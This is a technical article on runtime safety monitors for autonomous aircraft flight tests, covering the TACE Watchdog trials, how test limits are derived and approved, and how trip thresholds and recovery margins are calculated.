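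The simulated vehicles also react to the drone. Each has its own decision-making program, which uses only information that the vehicle could have detected or received by radio. A simulated target can flee when the drone approaches, but only if it could have detected the drone or received word of it by radio. People can also steer some of the simulated vehicles. Test engineers call this mixture "live, virtual and constructive". Live vehicles are real, virtual ones are simulations with a human operator, and constructive ones are simulations that software controls.

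With this arrangement, the drone can break a limit when there is nothing to hit. Testers can place a simulated aircraft in its path and learn, without risking a collision, whether the autonomy keeps its distance. They can also draw a boundary well inside the available airspace, so a drone that overshoots it is still over safe ground. In Thuloweit (2019), *Emerging Technologies CTF conducts first autonomous flight test*, Riley Livermore, who led the autonomy work at Edwards, adds that one real aircraft can fly in formation with a virtual wingman under a simulated loss of satellite navigation.

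The drone is still real, so a simulated obstacle could make the autonomy swerve towards a real aircraft. The Watchdog therefore needs the true positions of real vehicles, whatever data the autonomy receives. In one of the first TACE flights, the drone was interacting with a simulated vehicle when it broke its minimum distance and then steered clear of the real vehicles on the range.

### The flight tests

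APL and the Air Force have published accounts of five sets of tests with the Watchdog on board.

| Date and place | Aircraft | Provoked violation | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland | Unicorn, a small drone | Boundaries and no-go areas, distance to other vehicles, maximum bank angle | Watchdog prevented unsafe actions |
| By 2018, Edwards, California | Lynx, a hand-launched drone | Ten scenarios with combinations of boundaries, distance, aircraft limits and lost link | Watchdog carried out the planned remedies |
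| 26–28 February 2019, Edwards | Lynx | Approach to a virtual border | TACE turned the drone back |
| 25 July 2019, Edwards | Jet-powered drone, about 12 feet long | Flight out of bounds (planned) | None given |
| July 2023, Eglin, Florida | Osprey MK III | Flight out of its airspace | Watchdog disengaged the autonomy each time |

At Aberdeen, the Unicorn shared the range with a real radio-controlled rotorcraft and a real ground vehicle. A second phase replaced the rotorcraft with a fixed-wing drone and added three-dimensional no-fly zones. D'Amico also lists an emergency stop, a minimum altitude and a lost link among the later demonstrations. Scheidt and colleagues conclude that the on-board system can prevent decisions that testers defined as unsafe, but they don't report how many times it tripped or how far the drone overshot a limit.

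In between, the Navy's Atlantic Test Range adopted part of TACE to move drones safely through a corridor between two areas of restricted airspace. It did not want to put another processor on the aircraft. The resulting system, GUARDIAN, advised a human operator on the ground. Its demonstration in Maryland went well but provides little evidence about automatic disengagement, because GUARDIAN left the response to the operator.

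The Edwards tests used the Lynx because it was cheap and reliable to launch and land. The Lynx tests had the most varied violations. In one scenario, two drones left the same holding point to search for a simulated ground vehicle. One found it and sent the vehicle's position to the other, which flew over to help and came too close. This triggered the Watchdog, and both drones stopped tracking and flew to separate holding points, because a shared one would have brought them together again.

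This conflict could occur without either drone malfunctioning. The second drone flew to the target because the search called for it, and the conflict arose because the two aircraft were cooperating on one task. A test of a single drone would not have produced it. Both aircraft were live, so there was a real risk of collision, and the minimum distance had to leave them room to separate.

The Edwards unit counted its three days in February 2019 as its first autonomy flight test, although Lutz and colleagues had already reported the ten scenarios there. During those days, the Lynx also tracked a simulated ground vehicle without human commands.

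Five months later, the same unit moved from a drone that flew at 30 knots to a jet that could reach about 250. Casem (2019), in *TACE lays down foundation for future UAV test safety*, quotes its chief engineer, Jeff Jessen, as saying the goal was to verify the "autonomy safety net". The jet was to fly itself out of bounds, and TACE would then take over and bring it to a safe point. Casem reports that the flight took place but not whether the jet crossed a limit or how far it went. The omission matters because the earlier successes do not show that the Watchdog would turn the jet back in time. At 250 knots, the jet's turning radius is about 70 times that of the slower drone at the same bank angle.

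The jet flight was part of Skyborg, an Air Force programme to develop autonomy for uncrewed combat aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory has since ended Skyborg and passed its work to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which is developing uncrewed jets to fly with crewed fighters.

### What stopped the aircraft at Eglin

The Eglin flights, in which the team programmed an Osprey to leave its airspace, drew the most public attention, and some of the coverage misdescribed them. *Complete the mission or follow the rules?*, an article on the US military news site Sandboxx, presented the test as a question of whether the plane would respect its limits or its "onboard AI" would "decide it had to follow orders at all costs." The article described how the Watchdog intervened, then concluded that the plane's "AI made the right decision."

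According to the DVIDS account, the autonomy under test headed for the boundary every time, and the separate Watchdog stopped it. Neither system weighed the mission against the rules. The autonomy followed its programming, and the Watchdog applied a limit and response that people had chosen before take-off.

The mistake matters because it treats evidence about a safety monitor as evidence about whether an AI system can be trusted. The five flights don't show whether an autonomy would respect a boundary without a Watchdog. A different autonomy on the same aircraft would have produced the same result if it had flown the same path.

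### Use since 2024

In January 2024, AFWERX, the innovation arm of the Department of the Air Force, opened a programme called Autonomy Prime to test private companies' autonomy software. Johns Hopkins APL announced that TACE would provide the Watchdog and the simulated environment for the programme's test aircraft. Chris Eaton, its TACE project manager, was previously chief engineer of the Edwards test unit. APL says in *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime* that it will extend TACE to new vehicles and missions as the programme advances.

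The programme's main site is the proving ground at Duke Field, where the 2023 Osprey flights took place. Clouse (2024), in *AFWERX launches new Prime program*, reports that the Air Force chose it partly because it lies in restricted airspace and has several safety mechanisms. The programme's chief, Bryan Ralston, said that such a "sandbox" would let developers correct their software in hours instead of weeks, because they would not need a new approval process each time they found a bug.

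Outside developers have used the site since October 2023, but the published accounts of their flights do not name TACE. The first was Near Earth Autonomy, which brought its own eight-foot drone. The drone similarly ran complex autonomy functions on one computer and safety-critical software on another, according to King's *AI, autonomy proving ground hosts first 3rd-party developer*. King's *Developer, AF aerial systems conduct flight test together* reports that a year later the company's drone detected an Air Force drone in flight and avoided it on two successive flights. These flights tested the company's own avoidance system, so they do not add to the evidence for the Watchdog.

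The outside software that the Osprey carried in August 2025 estimated the aircraft's position without satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or fake. King (2025), in *Autonomy Proving Ground advances with first alternative navigation flight*, says operators monitored the flight with several cameras and data-gathering equipment, but does not say whether the Watchdog was active. A cut-off for this kind of test needs a position source other than the estimate being tested.

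The proving ground's other large effort uses crewed aircraft. In July 2026, AI agents began to control modified F-16 fighters in flight while pilots in the cockpit monitored them, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The July 2023 flights are the latest in which a published account describes the TACE Watchdog taking control from an autonomy.

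## Which limits are monitored, and who sets them?

The TACE flights included deliberate violations of boundaries and of limits on distance to other vehicles, bank angle and the radio link. Other test programmes also monitor the battery, navigation data quality and software health.

Most of the examples in the table below come from three sources. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues) describes safety software for a NASA research drone with eight rotors. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the rules for mock dogfights in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carries pilots. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test called "Have Leash", in which a neural network would fly one crewed aircraft into formation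 with another.

| Limit family | What the monitor measures | Hazard | Published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace boundaries and no-fly zones | Position, or the predicted point of impact | Aircraft endangers people or traffic outside the cleared area | A warning in Ancel and colleagues if the drone would fall outside the boundary after losing all power |
| Altitude floor and ceiling | Altitude | Collision with the ground, or with traffic above | A 10,000-foot floor for the crewed X-62A, according to Shield AI |
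| Distance to other aircraft | Range to each aircraft | Mid-air collision | At least 1,000 feet in the same X-62A flights |
| Bank, load factor, airspeed and angle of attack | Attitude, acceleration and airflow | Loss of control or structural damage | Automatic trips on the crewed X-62A and a crewed Learjet, in Hobbs and colleagues |
| Fuel or battery | Remaining running time | Loss of power in flight | Less than 120 seconds of motor battery life, in Ancel and colleagues |
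| Navigation quality | Number and geometry of satellites in view | Wrong position | Immediate landing, in Ancel and colleagues |
| Lost link | Radio signal strength | Operators cannot intervene | Return and landing if the control link fails, in Ancel and colleagues |
| Health of the autonomy | Timing and plausibility of its commands | Aircraft follows a stale or impossible command | Checks for late, missing and unreasonable signals, in Hobbs and colleagues |

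On 16 March 2022, NASA flew its drone around a triangular route of about 1.6 kilometres, past real and simulated buildings. Testers adjusted the thresholds so that the drone would break several of them. The software chose a response each time but sent no commands to the autopilot. The team tested poor navigation and lost links only by playing edited flight recordings into the software. These tests are good evidence that the software recognises the conditions, but they do not show that the responses would work in the air.

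### What each limit protects

Limits on load factor, airspeed and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) protect the airframe. Too high a load factor can damage the structure, and too high an angle of attack makes the wing stall. Test teams may set these limits well inside what the aircraft can do. For example, the X-62A's test system confines experiments to part of the F-16's normal range of speeds and manoeuvres, which leaves the safety pilot room to recover. When people are on board, these limits also protect them, and Hobbs and colleagues treat harm to the pilot and structural damage as a single hazard.

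Geofences and minimum distances protect people, so they depend on where those people are. The same aircraft can therefore have different limits on each range. It can break these limits even when it is working properly.

Other limits are rules of the exercise. Shield AI lists its altitude floor and minimum separation as "knock-it-off" criteria, after the radio call that ends a mock fight. The ground around Edwards Air Force Base, where the X-62A is based, is about 2,300 feet above sea level, so a jet that dips just below 10,000 feet is still more than 7,000 feet above the ground. Crossing the floor ends the round, but the floor also contributes to safety by giving a diving jet several seconds to recover. The 1,000-foot separation is likewise both a rule and a safety limit, and it protects more directly because the opponent is a real F-16 with a pilot in it.

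The right response to a violation depends on which limit was broken. Ending the round is enough when a jet drops below the minimum altitude set for an exercise, but a drone heading out of the range towards a town may need flight termination. A team that used the same response for both would either destroy aircraft needlessly or react too mildly to a real danger.

Performance targets are not safety limits. Shield AI expected its software to win more than 90% of the fights it began on the attack and to lose fewer than 10% of those it began on the defensive. The software's readiness to fly was judged partly on the basis of those targets, but a safety monitor has no reason to act when the software loses a mock fight.

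### How the Have Leash study derived limits from hazards

Hobbs and colleagues used Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from Nancy Leveson's work at MIT. Many older methods focus on which parts might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly, or a person makes a poor decision. This suits autonomy because software can cause an accident by doing exactly what its developers built it to do.

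In the planned test, a pilot would fly the lead aircraft through a set manoeuvre. The wingman, a second aircraft, would stand in for an uncrewed one but carry a safety pilot and a test engineer. The neural network would command its pitch, roll, yaw and speed. A safety filter, which alters unsafe commands instead of cutting off their source, would prevent collisions and keep the wingman inside a geofence. A separate monitor would track quantities such as airspeed and angle of attack, and switch control to the safety pilot if any of them left its allowed range.

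The analysis began with five losses that the team wanted to avoid:

- death or injury
- damage to property on the ground
- damage to the aircraft
- the consequences of entering prohibited airspace
- failure to achieve the goals of the test

The last wastes money and puts pilots at further risk, because they have to fly again to collect the missing data.

The team then identified six hazards, which are conditions that could lead to these losses: the aircraft could come too close to something, lose control, leave its allowed airspace, manoeuvre too violently, fail to store its data or fail to carry out the planned operations. The team reversed each hazard to form a constraint. For example, leaving the allowed airspace became the constraint that the aircraft shall not leave it.

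A constraint of this kind is still too general to program. The team therefore drew a diagram of who commands what and what information comes back, and examined the signals in it. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The geofence provides an example of the whole chain:

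1. The loss is the consequence of entering prohibited airspace.
2. The hazard is that the aircraft leaves its allowed airspace.
3. The constraint is that it shall not do so.
4. An unsafe control action would be a correction from the filter that arrives too late.
5. This could happen if the filter's calculation took longer than one control cycle.
6. The requirement is that the filter must finish its calculation within part of a cycle.

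Several of the resulting requirements could not have come from a map of the range. For example, the filter cannot keep the aircraft inside a boundary if the aircraft is already outside it when the filter is switched on, so the engineer's control panel must check the starting position first. The panel must also check any new geofence the engineer types in and make the units obvious.

The same process produced the software health requirements. If the network sends nothing, the filter uses the network's last command. If there has never been a command, the filter assumes that the aircraft will continue its current manoeuvre. If the filter sends nothing, the safety pilot takes control. An uncrewed aircraft would need a trusted recovery action instead, since nobody on board could take over.

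Impossible commands are easier to detect than commands that are possible but wrong. The study gives the example of a speed in feet per second sent to a system that expects knots. A command of 500 feet per second is about 296 knots, but the system would read it as 500 knots. A fighter can fly at either speed, so a check against the aircraft's maximum speed would accept the command. Comparing it with the current speed would probably expose the mistake.

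The analysis also found that limits can interfere with each other. If the filter avoided a collision by turning harder than the separate monitor allowed, the monitor would switch it off mid-turn, leaving the safety pilot to avoid the collision. The study therefore requires the filter's manoeuvres to stay within the monitor's limits.

STPA helps a team work out which limits it needs, but their values have to come from other sources, such as structural data, range maps and simulation. The Have Leash requirements are early work for a hypothetical flight. They assume daylight, good weather and no other traffic close by, and that the crews would notice if conditions went beyond those the team had foreseen. The last assumption matters a lot because the requirements rely on the safety pilot to handle many of the scenarios.

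### Who proposes, reviews and approves the limits

At Edwards, limits take effect as part of a test package, which contains a test plan and a safety plan. Demsher describes the package as a contract between the test team and the commander who accepts the risk.

The test team proposes the limits. A project safety lead writes the safety plan with help from the unit's test safety officer and someone who operates the aircraft, and the test director is ultimately responsible for it. The team looks for hazards that the test adds to ordinary flying. A bird strike counts as one only if the test makes it more likely. For each hazard, the team records the causes, the effects, the steps to prevent it, and what people will do if it happens anyway.

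Staff compare "safety-of-test" parameters with their limits during each test point (a planned manoeuvre or condition), and watch "safety-of-flight" parameters throughout the flight. If one of these readings is unavailable, the test generally does not go ahead. An aircraft's position would naturally belong in the safety-of-flight group, because the aircraft can also leave its test range between test points.

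An independent review board, with at least a chair, a technical reviewer and someone with operational experience, then examines the plan. Reviewers must have no personal stake in the test's success, and the handbook advises against using the main contractor's staff. They normally receive the documents at least three working days before the meeting, and the ideal schedule starts 40 days before the test.

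The board can recommend a tighter limit but cannot force the team to adopt it. However, it sets the risk level, which determines who decides whether to approve the test. A squadron commander can approve a low-risk test, and a group commander a medium-risk one. High-risk tests currently go to the wing commander. The approving commander can attach conditions but does not set the risk level, and should stay away from the board's meeting to avoid influencing it. This makes it harder for someone who wants the test to go ahead to play down the danger.

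For small drones, the decision may stay with the squadron. The handbook rates the severity of losing a drone in the three smallest classes by its price, and the loss alone counts as catastrophic only if the drone costs at least $2.5 million. A crash that could injure someone is assessed separately.

Changing the safety plan after approval requires an amendment. The squadron commander can approve a minor one, but a newly identified hazard usually makes the amendment major, and the commander responsible for that level of risk must then approve it. This is awkward for systems whose boundaries can change in flight, such as TACE, and for Have Leash, where the crew would enter new geofences as range conditions changed. A team could address this by specifying in the plan who may move a boundary and how far.

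If the aircraft exceeds a safety limit, the team must pause the test and consult an independent safety officer. Once that officer confirms an "unexpected test event", only the approving commander or a superior can allow the affected test points to resume. Unrelated test points can continue if the team and the safety officer agree. An instrument error that looked like a violation does not count.

A planned Watchdog trip should not count either, because the Watchdog acts before the aircraft reaches the safety limit. But the handbook also lists hazards that occur unexpectedly often, so a long run of unplanned trips could halt a test even if the aircraft never crossed a limit. Teams that expect many trips would benefit from saying so in the safety plan.

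### What is hard to write as a limit

Autonomy software can obey every limit and still fly badly. During early X-62A flights, pilots found that Shield AI's software was too aggressive when it closed in for a gun shot. They suggested a rule of thumb tying its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the training, and Shield AI reports that precision and safety improved immediately. A monitor could enforce this rule because it can measure closing speed and distance, but no one could write the rule until pilots noticed the problem.

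Hobbs and colleagues met similar problems when they tried to describe good formation flying. One of their rules applies when the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally, and says that the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. A computer needs this in terms of measured positions:

s = d cos θ − a − b

Here s is the gap between the lead's tail and the wingman's nose, d is the horizontal distance between the two aircraft's reported positions, and θ is the wingman's angle from the line straight behind the lead. The lengths a and b run from those positions to the lead's tail and the wingman's nose, respectively. If a and b are both 25 feet and d is 120 feet, the gap is an acceptable 54 feet at 30 degrees but only 35 feet at 45 degrees, even though d is the same.

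The team kept this rule as a "soft" constraint, which the network would learn in training but the filter would not enforce. It did the same for jet wash, the turbulent air behind the lead aircraft's engine. A fixed boundary would not distinguish between crossing jet wash quickly, which may be harmless, and staying in it, which can cause loss of control. A time limit would be better, but the safe time depends on the aircraft, so the study left the judgement to the safety pilot. The study also requires the team to tell the pilot that the filter offers no protection here.

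Predictability is even harder to monitor, because no sensor can measure what the lead pilot expects. The study lists a wingman that manoeuvres unexpectedly, or forces the lead to change course, as a possible cause of several hazards. A limit on roll rate would catch the most violent unexpected manoeuvres but not a gentle turn in the wrong direction.

A series of decisions can put a drone at risk without breaking any limit. For example, a drone that flies downwind until it has used half its battery may be unable to get home against the wind. A 120-second battery limit would eventually make it land wherever it was. A monitor that compared the remaining battery life with the time needed to fly home would catch the mistake earlier, but it would have to estimate wind and power use.

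### A few broad limits or many narrow ones

Narrowly defined limits make it easy to explain why the monitor ended autonomous control. If it reports excessive sideslip, engineers know where to start looking. Airframes can also fail in many distinct ways, which is one reason the X-62A's test system checks more than 200 limits.

Each extra limit also adds a chance of a nuisance trip, for instance when sensor noise pushes a reading over its threshold. If each of 200 limits had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of tripping falsely during a test point, the chance of at least one false trip would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Real limits are often related, so the true figure would be different, but a team could still lose a lot of flight time to false trips.

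A broad limit can combine several readings into one judgement. Ancel and colleagues' software estimates the chance that the drone will lose control and the chance that a crash would hurt someone, then looks up the response in a table. In a simulated strong wind, it recommended flying back to land. A little later, the estimated chance of losing control was the same, but it recommended continuing because a building would have shielded people from a crash. A fixed wind limit would have triggered the same response both times.

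This flexibility makes the monitor harder to check. Experts set the probabilities for loss of control by hand. The first round of bench tests covered 92 combinations of conditions and exposed a design error, and every case passed after the team corrected it. The table can also produce questionable recommendations. When the battery limit tripped over a crowded area, the software recommended landing immediately, even though it estimated a 71% chance of a casualty if the aircraft crashed. A controlled landing is safer than a crash, but two minutes of battery might have been enough to reach an emptier place.

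NASA monitored its limits with software built to different standards. The boundary monitor ran on isolated hardware, and its developers followed NASA's rules for safety-critical software. The software that assessed the other risks and chose the response met a less demanding standard. Giving the strictest treatment to a few simple limits that protect the public is a sensible compromise that leaves engineers free to add narrower limits for the airframe. However, the boundary monitor's warnings reached the autopilot through the less rigorously developed software, so a fault there could have blocked a correct warning.

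## How early must the system act?

The recovery action has to succeed between the trip threshold and the safety limit, so the width of that band sets how early the monitor must act. A monitor that tripped only at the limit would always act too late, because the aircraft keeps moving outwards while the monitor detects the breach, the switch changes over and the turn develops. In that time a jet at 250 knots can cover more than two kilometres, and even a small drone can cover a hundred metres.

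### Flying straight at a boundary

Suppose that an aircraft is flying level towards a geofence, at a right angle to it and with the wind behind it. The recovery action is a level turn away from the boundary. The monitor must act when the aircraft is this far from the boundary:

distance = (V + W)·t + R + W·t_turn + e

V is the airspeed, W is the tailwind, and t is the delay while the system checks the position, switches control and rolls the aircraft into the turn. During the delay the aircraft flies at a ground speed of V + W, so it moves (V + W)·t closer to the limit.

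The aircraft then has to turn 90 degrees to fly parallel to the boundary, which brings it closer by one turn radius, R = V² / (g·tan φ), where φ is the bank angle. The turn takes t_turn = (π/2)·R / V, during which the wind pushes the aircraft outwards by a further W·t_turn. The last term, e, allows for error in the measured position.

The table works the formula for two aircraft. The first five rows are assumptions for illustration.

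| | Jet | Small aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed V | 250 knots (129 m/s) | 15 m/s |
| Bank angle φ | 45° | 30° |
| Tailwind W | 10 m/s | 5 m/s |
| Delay t | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Navigation error e | 20 m | 20 m |
| Distance during the delay | 347 m | 50 m |
| Turn radius R | 1,686 m | 40 m |
| Wind drift during the turn | 206 m | 21 m |
| Total margin | about 2.3 km | about 130 m |

The turn radius makes up three-quarters of the jet's margin, so a faster monitor would help very little. Cutting the delay by a second would shorten the margin by 139 metres. Banking at 60 degrees instead of 45 would shrink it to about 1.5 kilometres, but the wings would have to carry twice the aircraft's weight. For the small aircraft, the delay takes up almost as much distance as the turn (50 metres against 61, including wind drift), and cutting the delay by a second would shorten the 130-metre margin by 20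 metres.

The formula covers the turn only until the aircraft is parallel to the boundary. A tailwind is still pushing the aircraft outwards at that point, so it has to turn slightly further, which adds about 5 metres for the jet and 2 metres for the small aircraft. If the wind blows faster than the small aircraft can fly, no turn will bring it back, so the test team also needs a wind limit for take-off.

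A multirotor can brake instead of turning. If it tilts back by φ, its stopping distance is V² / (2g·tan φ), which is half the turn radius, or about 20 metres at the small aircraft's speed and angle. Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows guidance from the German aviation authority, adds a reaction distance and several position errors to this braking distance.

For small fixed-wing aircraft, the system must also allow for the roll into the turn. Many geofence methods assume an aircraft can bank instantly. In *Trajectory Estimation for Geo-Fencing Applications on Small-Size Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Theile, Yu and colleagues calculated how far this assumption misplaces the centre of the turn. The error is 37% of the turn radius for a trainer with a 1.6-metre wingspan and 60% for a 4-metre sailplane, compared with about 8% for a Cessna 177 and 2% for a Boeing 747.

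The shifts are much larger if the aircraft is already banked hard the other way, at 133% for the trainer and more than 200% for the sailplane. An autonomy under test could easily be turning towards the boundary when the monitor acts. The delay t should therefore include the time needed to roll out of the steepest bank the autonomy is allowed to use.

### Diving towards an altitude floor

Likewise, the altitude threshold must be above the floor by the descent rate times the delay, plus the height the aircraft loses while it rolls upright and pulls out of the dive, plus the altitude error.

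Even experts can misjudge the height lost in the pull-out. In 2009, the test pilot David Cooley died when his F-22 hit the ground after a high-speed test. Colleagues were surprised to learn that a jet in a vertical dive at Mach 1.6 (1.6 times the speed of sound) needs about 13,000 feet to pull out, even at 9g. *Time Safety Margin* (Gray, 2016), a handbook from the US Air Force Test Pilot School, describes the measure that testers at Edwards developed in response.

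Time safety margin is the number of seconds an aircraft could continue along the worst part of its dive before the planned recovery would be too late to keep it from hitting the ground. The worst part is where the aircraft combines its lowest altitude with its fastest descent. Testers use this margin to plan dives in crewed aircraft, but a monitor could calculate it in flight, using the altitude floor instead of the ground, and trip when too few seconds remain.

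A threshold in seconds adapts to speed, unlike one in feet. Fighter pilots have a rule of thumb that the dive angle in degrees should not exceed the altitude in feet divided by 100, so a 40-degree dive is acceptable at 4,000 feet. Gray calculated the time safety margin for a 5g recovery from that dive. The margin is 16.9 seconds at Mach 0.3, which is far more than necessary, and 2.7 seconds at Mach 0.9. At Mach 1.5 it is minus 1.9 seconds, so the aircraft is already certain to hit the ground. For a 4-second margin in the same dive, the aircraft must start its recovery at 1,230 feet at Mach 0.3 and at 9,950 feet at Mach 1.5.

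An error in dive angle reduces the margin most in shallow dives, where a pilot might feel safe. Gray considers a jet at Mach 0.9 that has 8 seconds of margin in a 5-degree dive. If it dives 10 degrees more steeply than planned, the margin falls to 1.4 seconds. The same error in a 70-degree dive reduces the margin only from 8 seconds to 6.6, because the jet was already descending almost as fast as it could.

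The margin can also fall by more than one second for each second of delay if the dive is still getting steeper, for example because the aircraft is upside down. At 600 knots, an inverted jet pulling 1g steepens its dive by about 3.6 degrees per second, so it could add those extra 10 degrees in under three seconds, and it would still have to roll upright. A monitor that trips when the margin reaches a fixed number of seconds would then act too late. It needs to include its own delay in the prediction or track how quickly the margin is shrinking. Demsher lists this rate of change among the accepted measures of risk at Edwards and tells reviewers not to rely on the margin alone.

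The U.S. Air Force (2022) sets precautions for test dives according to the time margin. With 8 seconds or more, normal procedures are enough. Below 4 seconds, someone or something must back up the pilot's decision to recover, and below 2.5 seconds the pilot needs two backups. Below 1.5 seconds, a human who backs up the warning system no longer counts as reducing the risk, but the team may use an automatic recovery system. Planners may assume at most 90% of the aircraft's available performance, which leaves a reserve in case the recovery goes worse than planned.

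An automatic system can safely wait longer than a person could before ending autonomy, but if it fails after waiting that long, a safety pilot has no time to step in. A team that wants the safety pilot to be a real backup has to set the automatic threshold early enough for the pilot to notice a failure and step in.

### Predicting the recovery

A margin that is right for an aircraft flying straight at a boundary is far too large for one flying alongside it. With a fixed margin of 2.3 kilometres on every side, the jet in the table could use only 29% of a square test area 10 kilometres on each side, and less than 1% of one 5 kilometres on each side.

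Alternatively, the monitor can keep simulating the recovery action from the aircraft's current state and switch to it while the recovery would still succeed, as Hobbs and colleagues describe. The jet could then fly close to the boundary as long as it was parallel to it or heading away.

Theile and colleagues built a monitor that predicts a full left turn and a full right turn at every time step, allowing for the time the aircraft takes to roll. It intervenes only if both turns would cross the geofence. It then commands the turn that was safe most recently and holds it until the aircraft is flying away from the boundary. That turn stopped being safe up to one time step earlier, so the system needs some margin, though the designers included it mainly for wind, which small aircraft often can't measure.

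The prediction was more accurate than those of two existing methods in simulated 30-second sequences of rolls, and the team also flew the monitor on the trainer. The monitor needs little computation because it checks only a few points on each predicted path, such as those where the aircraft would be parallel to an edge.

The test area's shape can also make prediction necessary. In a narrow corner, turning away from one edge may take the aircraft across the next. The method in *Geofencing Motion Planning for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* checks whether the aircraft's turning circles would intersect the fence, and accounts for such corners.

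### Allowing for every likely disturbance

A single predicted path is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. A gust, a heavier load or a weaker engine will take the aircraft off that path. Some systems therefore calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could be in after a given time if disturbances stay within stated bounds.

Abate, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions*, describe a switching rule based on reachable sets. Designers first find a small backup set, the states in which the vehicle can remain under its backup controller. At each update, the system then does the following:

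1. It reads the current state and the command from the untrusted controller.
2. It calculates every state that the vehicle could reach if it followed the command for a short time.
3. From all of those states, it calculates where the vehicle could go under the backup controller.
4. If the vehicle would break no limit on the way, and would end up entirely inside the backup set, the system passes the command on. Otherwise, it switches to the backup controller.

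This check applies the Simplex test to every state the vehicle might reach. If a command fails the check, the vehicle has not yet followed it, and the previous check has shown that the backup controller works from the current state. Designers can use proofs to work out how often the check must run.

The calculation is hard to do fast enough. Abate and colleagues split the equations of motion into parts that push each quantity up and parts that push it down. One simulation then gives the highest and lowest values each quantity could reach. These values define a box that contains the whole reachable set and some states the vehicle could never reach.

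The rule was tested on a ground-based spacecraft simulator. A person steered it with a joystick, and the system overrode commands that would have pointed it too far from a set direction. Each check took about a millisecond, and the controller updated about 10 times a second.

The same group at the Georgia Institute of Technology has also flown a version on two 700-gram quadrotors. In *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs*, Llanes, Abate and Coogan ordered both drones to fly to the same point, which would have made them collide. The backup controller acted like springs pulling the drones towards a separation of one metre horizontally and one metre vertically. The system looked up to one second ahead and calculated the reachable set in less than 5 milliseconds, so it could update the commands 100 times a second. The drones settled on either side of the target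 point, a safe distance apart.

This system used control barrier functions to alter unsafe commands, and switched fully to the backup only if it could find no acceptable alteration. Altering a command, like switching to the backup, has to begin while recovery is still possible.

The flight is good evidence that a small on-board computer can do the calculation in time, but it provides little evidence about gusts. Llanes and colleagues assumed disturbances of at most 0.0001 metres per second squared, about a hundred-thousandth of the acceleration due to gravity, and cameras around the test area tracked both drones. Outdoors, the bounds would have to be much wider, which would enlarge the reachable set and make the system step in sooner.

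The method also needs much more computation as aircraft are added. Eight quantities described the two drones, which could move only in a vertical plane, and the system had to check all 2⁸ = 256 corners of each box. A third drone would add five quantities and raise the number of corners to 8,192.

### Late trips and nuisance trips

Every way of setting the threshold trades late trips against nuisance trips. A late trip happens when the monitor acts too late for the recovery action to keep the aircraft inside the limit. Moving the threshold inwards prevents late trips but causes more nuisance trips, which stop flights that would have been fine.

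Better prediction can reduce both late trips and nuisance trips. If the monitor's wind estimate is accurate to within 2 metres a second instead of 10, the monitor can wait longer before acting without increasing the risk. Once prediction is as good as the team can make it, any further reduction in late trips will cause more nuisance trips.

Sensor noise raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose one position reading in a thousand falsely shows a breach. If the monitor acts only after two such readings in a row, and the errors are independent, false alarms fall to about one in a million. At 10 readings a second, the wait adds 0.1 seconds to the delay and 14 metres to the jet's margin, which is worthwhile. But errors in satellite positions often last for many readings, and a second reading does not filter those out.

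A late trip is usually much worse than a nuisance trip, since it may lead to a lost aircraft or an injury on the ground, while a nuisance trip normally wastes a few minutes of flight time. This favors an early threshold, but real breaches are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 10 out of 1,000 test points would really break a limit, and the monitor catches all 10 but also trips on 5% of the others, about 50 of its 60 trips will be unnecessary. Test teams may then start to ignore trips or loosen the limits, and pilots may react in similar ways.

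Pilots' habits suggest how early a cut-off can act before it becomes a nuisance. Gray reports that qualified fighter pilots flew weapons delivery patterns in a T-38 jet trainer to help test the bands for time safety margin. The pilots were uncomfortable with four seconds of margin, and none went below three seconds without recovering earlier than planned. A cut-off at 1.5 seconds would therefore rarely interrupt a dive that a pilot considered normal.

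A nuisance trip can also be dangerous. On the forum for PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, two users have reported trips that occurred before the drone reached the limit. In one post, *False Geofence Trigger*, a quadcopter tripped its geofence although its track did not appear to reach the boundary. The user was accelerating forward at the time and suspected the autopilot's predictive function, which may have predicted that the drone would overshoot.

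The other post, *Geofence Altitude Premature Trigger and Overshoot Loop*, describes a drone whose 30-metre altitude limit triggered at about 24 metres. The autopilot then set a target altitude several metres above the drone's position, so it climbed towards the limit. When the pilot moved the sticks without changing flight mode, the limit triggered again with a higher target and the drone climbed further. Both posts are single user reports, and neither establishes the cause. But the second shows that triggering early is safe only if the recovery action is also safe.

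### Choosing the miss rate in advance

Test teams usually set thresholds using physics and a safety factor, but this doesn't show how often the monitor will be late. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, tried conformal prediction, a statistical method that lets the team choose that rate. It sets a threshold by ranking past examples and doesn't require the errors to follow any particular distribution.

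The study simulated a crewed aircraft. In each run, a pilot pushed the rudder one way and then the other, for a second each, a standard manoeuvre for measuring how an aircraft handles. The aircraft's characteristics varied at random within a known range, because test pilots often fly aircraft whose behaviour nobody has fully measured. A run became unsafe if the sideways acceleration reached 0.5g, and the aim was to warn the pilot at least 0.25 seconds before that.

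The monitor worked in three stages. It first used the last three sensor readings, taken 0.05 seconds apart, to predict the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds later. It then compared the prediction with examples from earlier simulations and gave it a score:

s = (squared distance to the nearest unsafe example) − (squared distance to the nearest safe example)

A low score means the predicted state resembles the unsafe examples more closely than the safe ones. In the last stage, the monitor gave an alert if the score fell to or below a threshold.

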